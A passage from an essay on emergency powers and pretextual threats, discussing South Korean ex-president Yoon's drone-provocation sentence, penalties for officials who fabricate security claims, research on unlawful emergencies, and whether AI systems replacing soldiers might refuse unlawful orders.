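Officials have less reason to invent a threat if they might go to prison for it. South Korea is a rare example of such punishment. Prosecutors said that President Yoon ordered drones into North Korea around October 2024, two months before he declared martial law, to provoke a military response that would justify the declaration. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the court called the plan highly reprehensible. In February another court had sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection, and he has appealed that sentence.

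In the drone case, prosecutors brought charges of benefiting the enemy and abuse of authority. They could rely on the flights themselves, including a crash that leaked military secrets, and did not need a special offence of making a false security claim. Most pretexts involve no such separate crime, and no leader has gone to prison for the claims about Iraq's weapons or about genocide in Donbas.

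Courts could try Yoon because he had lost power, so the threat of prison gives leaders another reason to hold on to office. Harsh penalties could also make honest officials hesitate when signs of an attack are uncertain. A penalty should therefore require proof that the official fabricated evidence for the claim or knew it was false. For honest mistakes, the government could pay compensation, as the Siracusa Principles recommend for people who suffer injustice during an emergency. Compensation would also weaken the threat of idling a company's chips for 45 days.

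### Do safeguards bind only the willing?

A sceptic can object that all these rules restrain only governments that already intend to follow them, so they slow down honest governments in a real crisis without stopping the worst ones. Russia ignored an order from the International Court of Justice, and Bjørnskov and colleagues found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their own constitutions in an emergency.

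The objection is largely right about Putin, but most governments are not simply willing or unwilling to obey the law. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and also more likely in countries with better rule of law. Governments that usually obey the law evidently break it under pressure. Unlawful behaviour was also more common where emergency provisions were more permissive, which is some evidence that drafting matters, although these countries may differ in other ways.

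Safeguards can still make abuse harder, even for a leader who despises them, because leaders depend on other people to carry out their orders. Yoon ignored the rule about his Cabinet and sent soldiers to surround the National Assembly. Lawmakers got through the blockade and voted to end martial law within hours, which gave soldiers and ministers a clear legal reason to stop obeying. The Israel Democracy Institute also credits mass protests, parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces.

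Breaking a procedure also leaves evidence. A missing Cabinet discussion or a memorandum written after the decision is much easier to prove than a motive. Governments learn from this, so a careful official will hold the meeting and date the memorandum correctly. But following the procedure takes time and involves more people, any of whom may object or talk to a journalist.

AI could weaken this protection. If Patel is right that AI systems will eventually do the work of soldiers and police, a future president might not need many people to carry out an unlawful order. Whether the systems refused would depend on how their developers had trained them and who could change that training. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons as a threat to its chain of command, but in a case like Yoon's, similar limits could help obstruct an unlawful order, as the soldiers' hesitation did.
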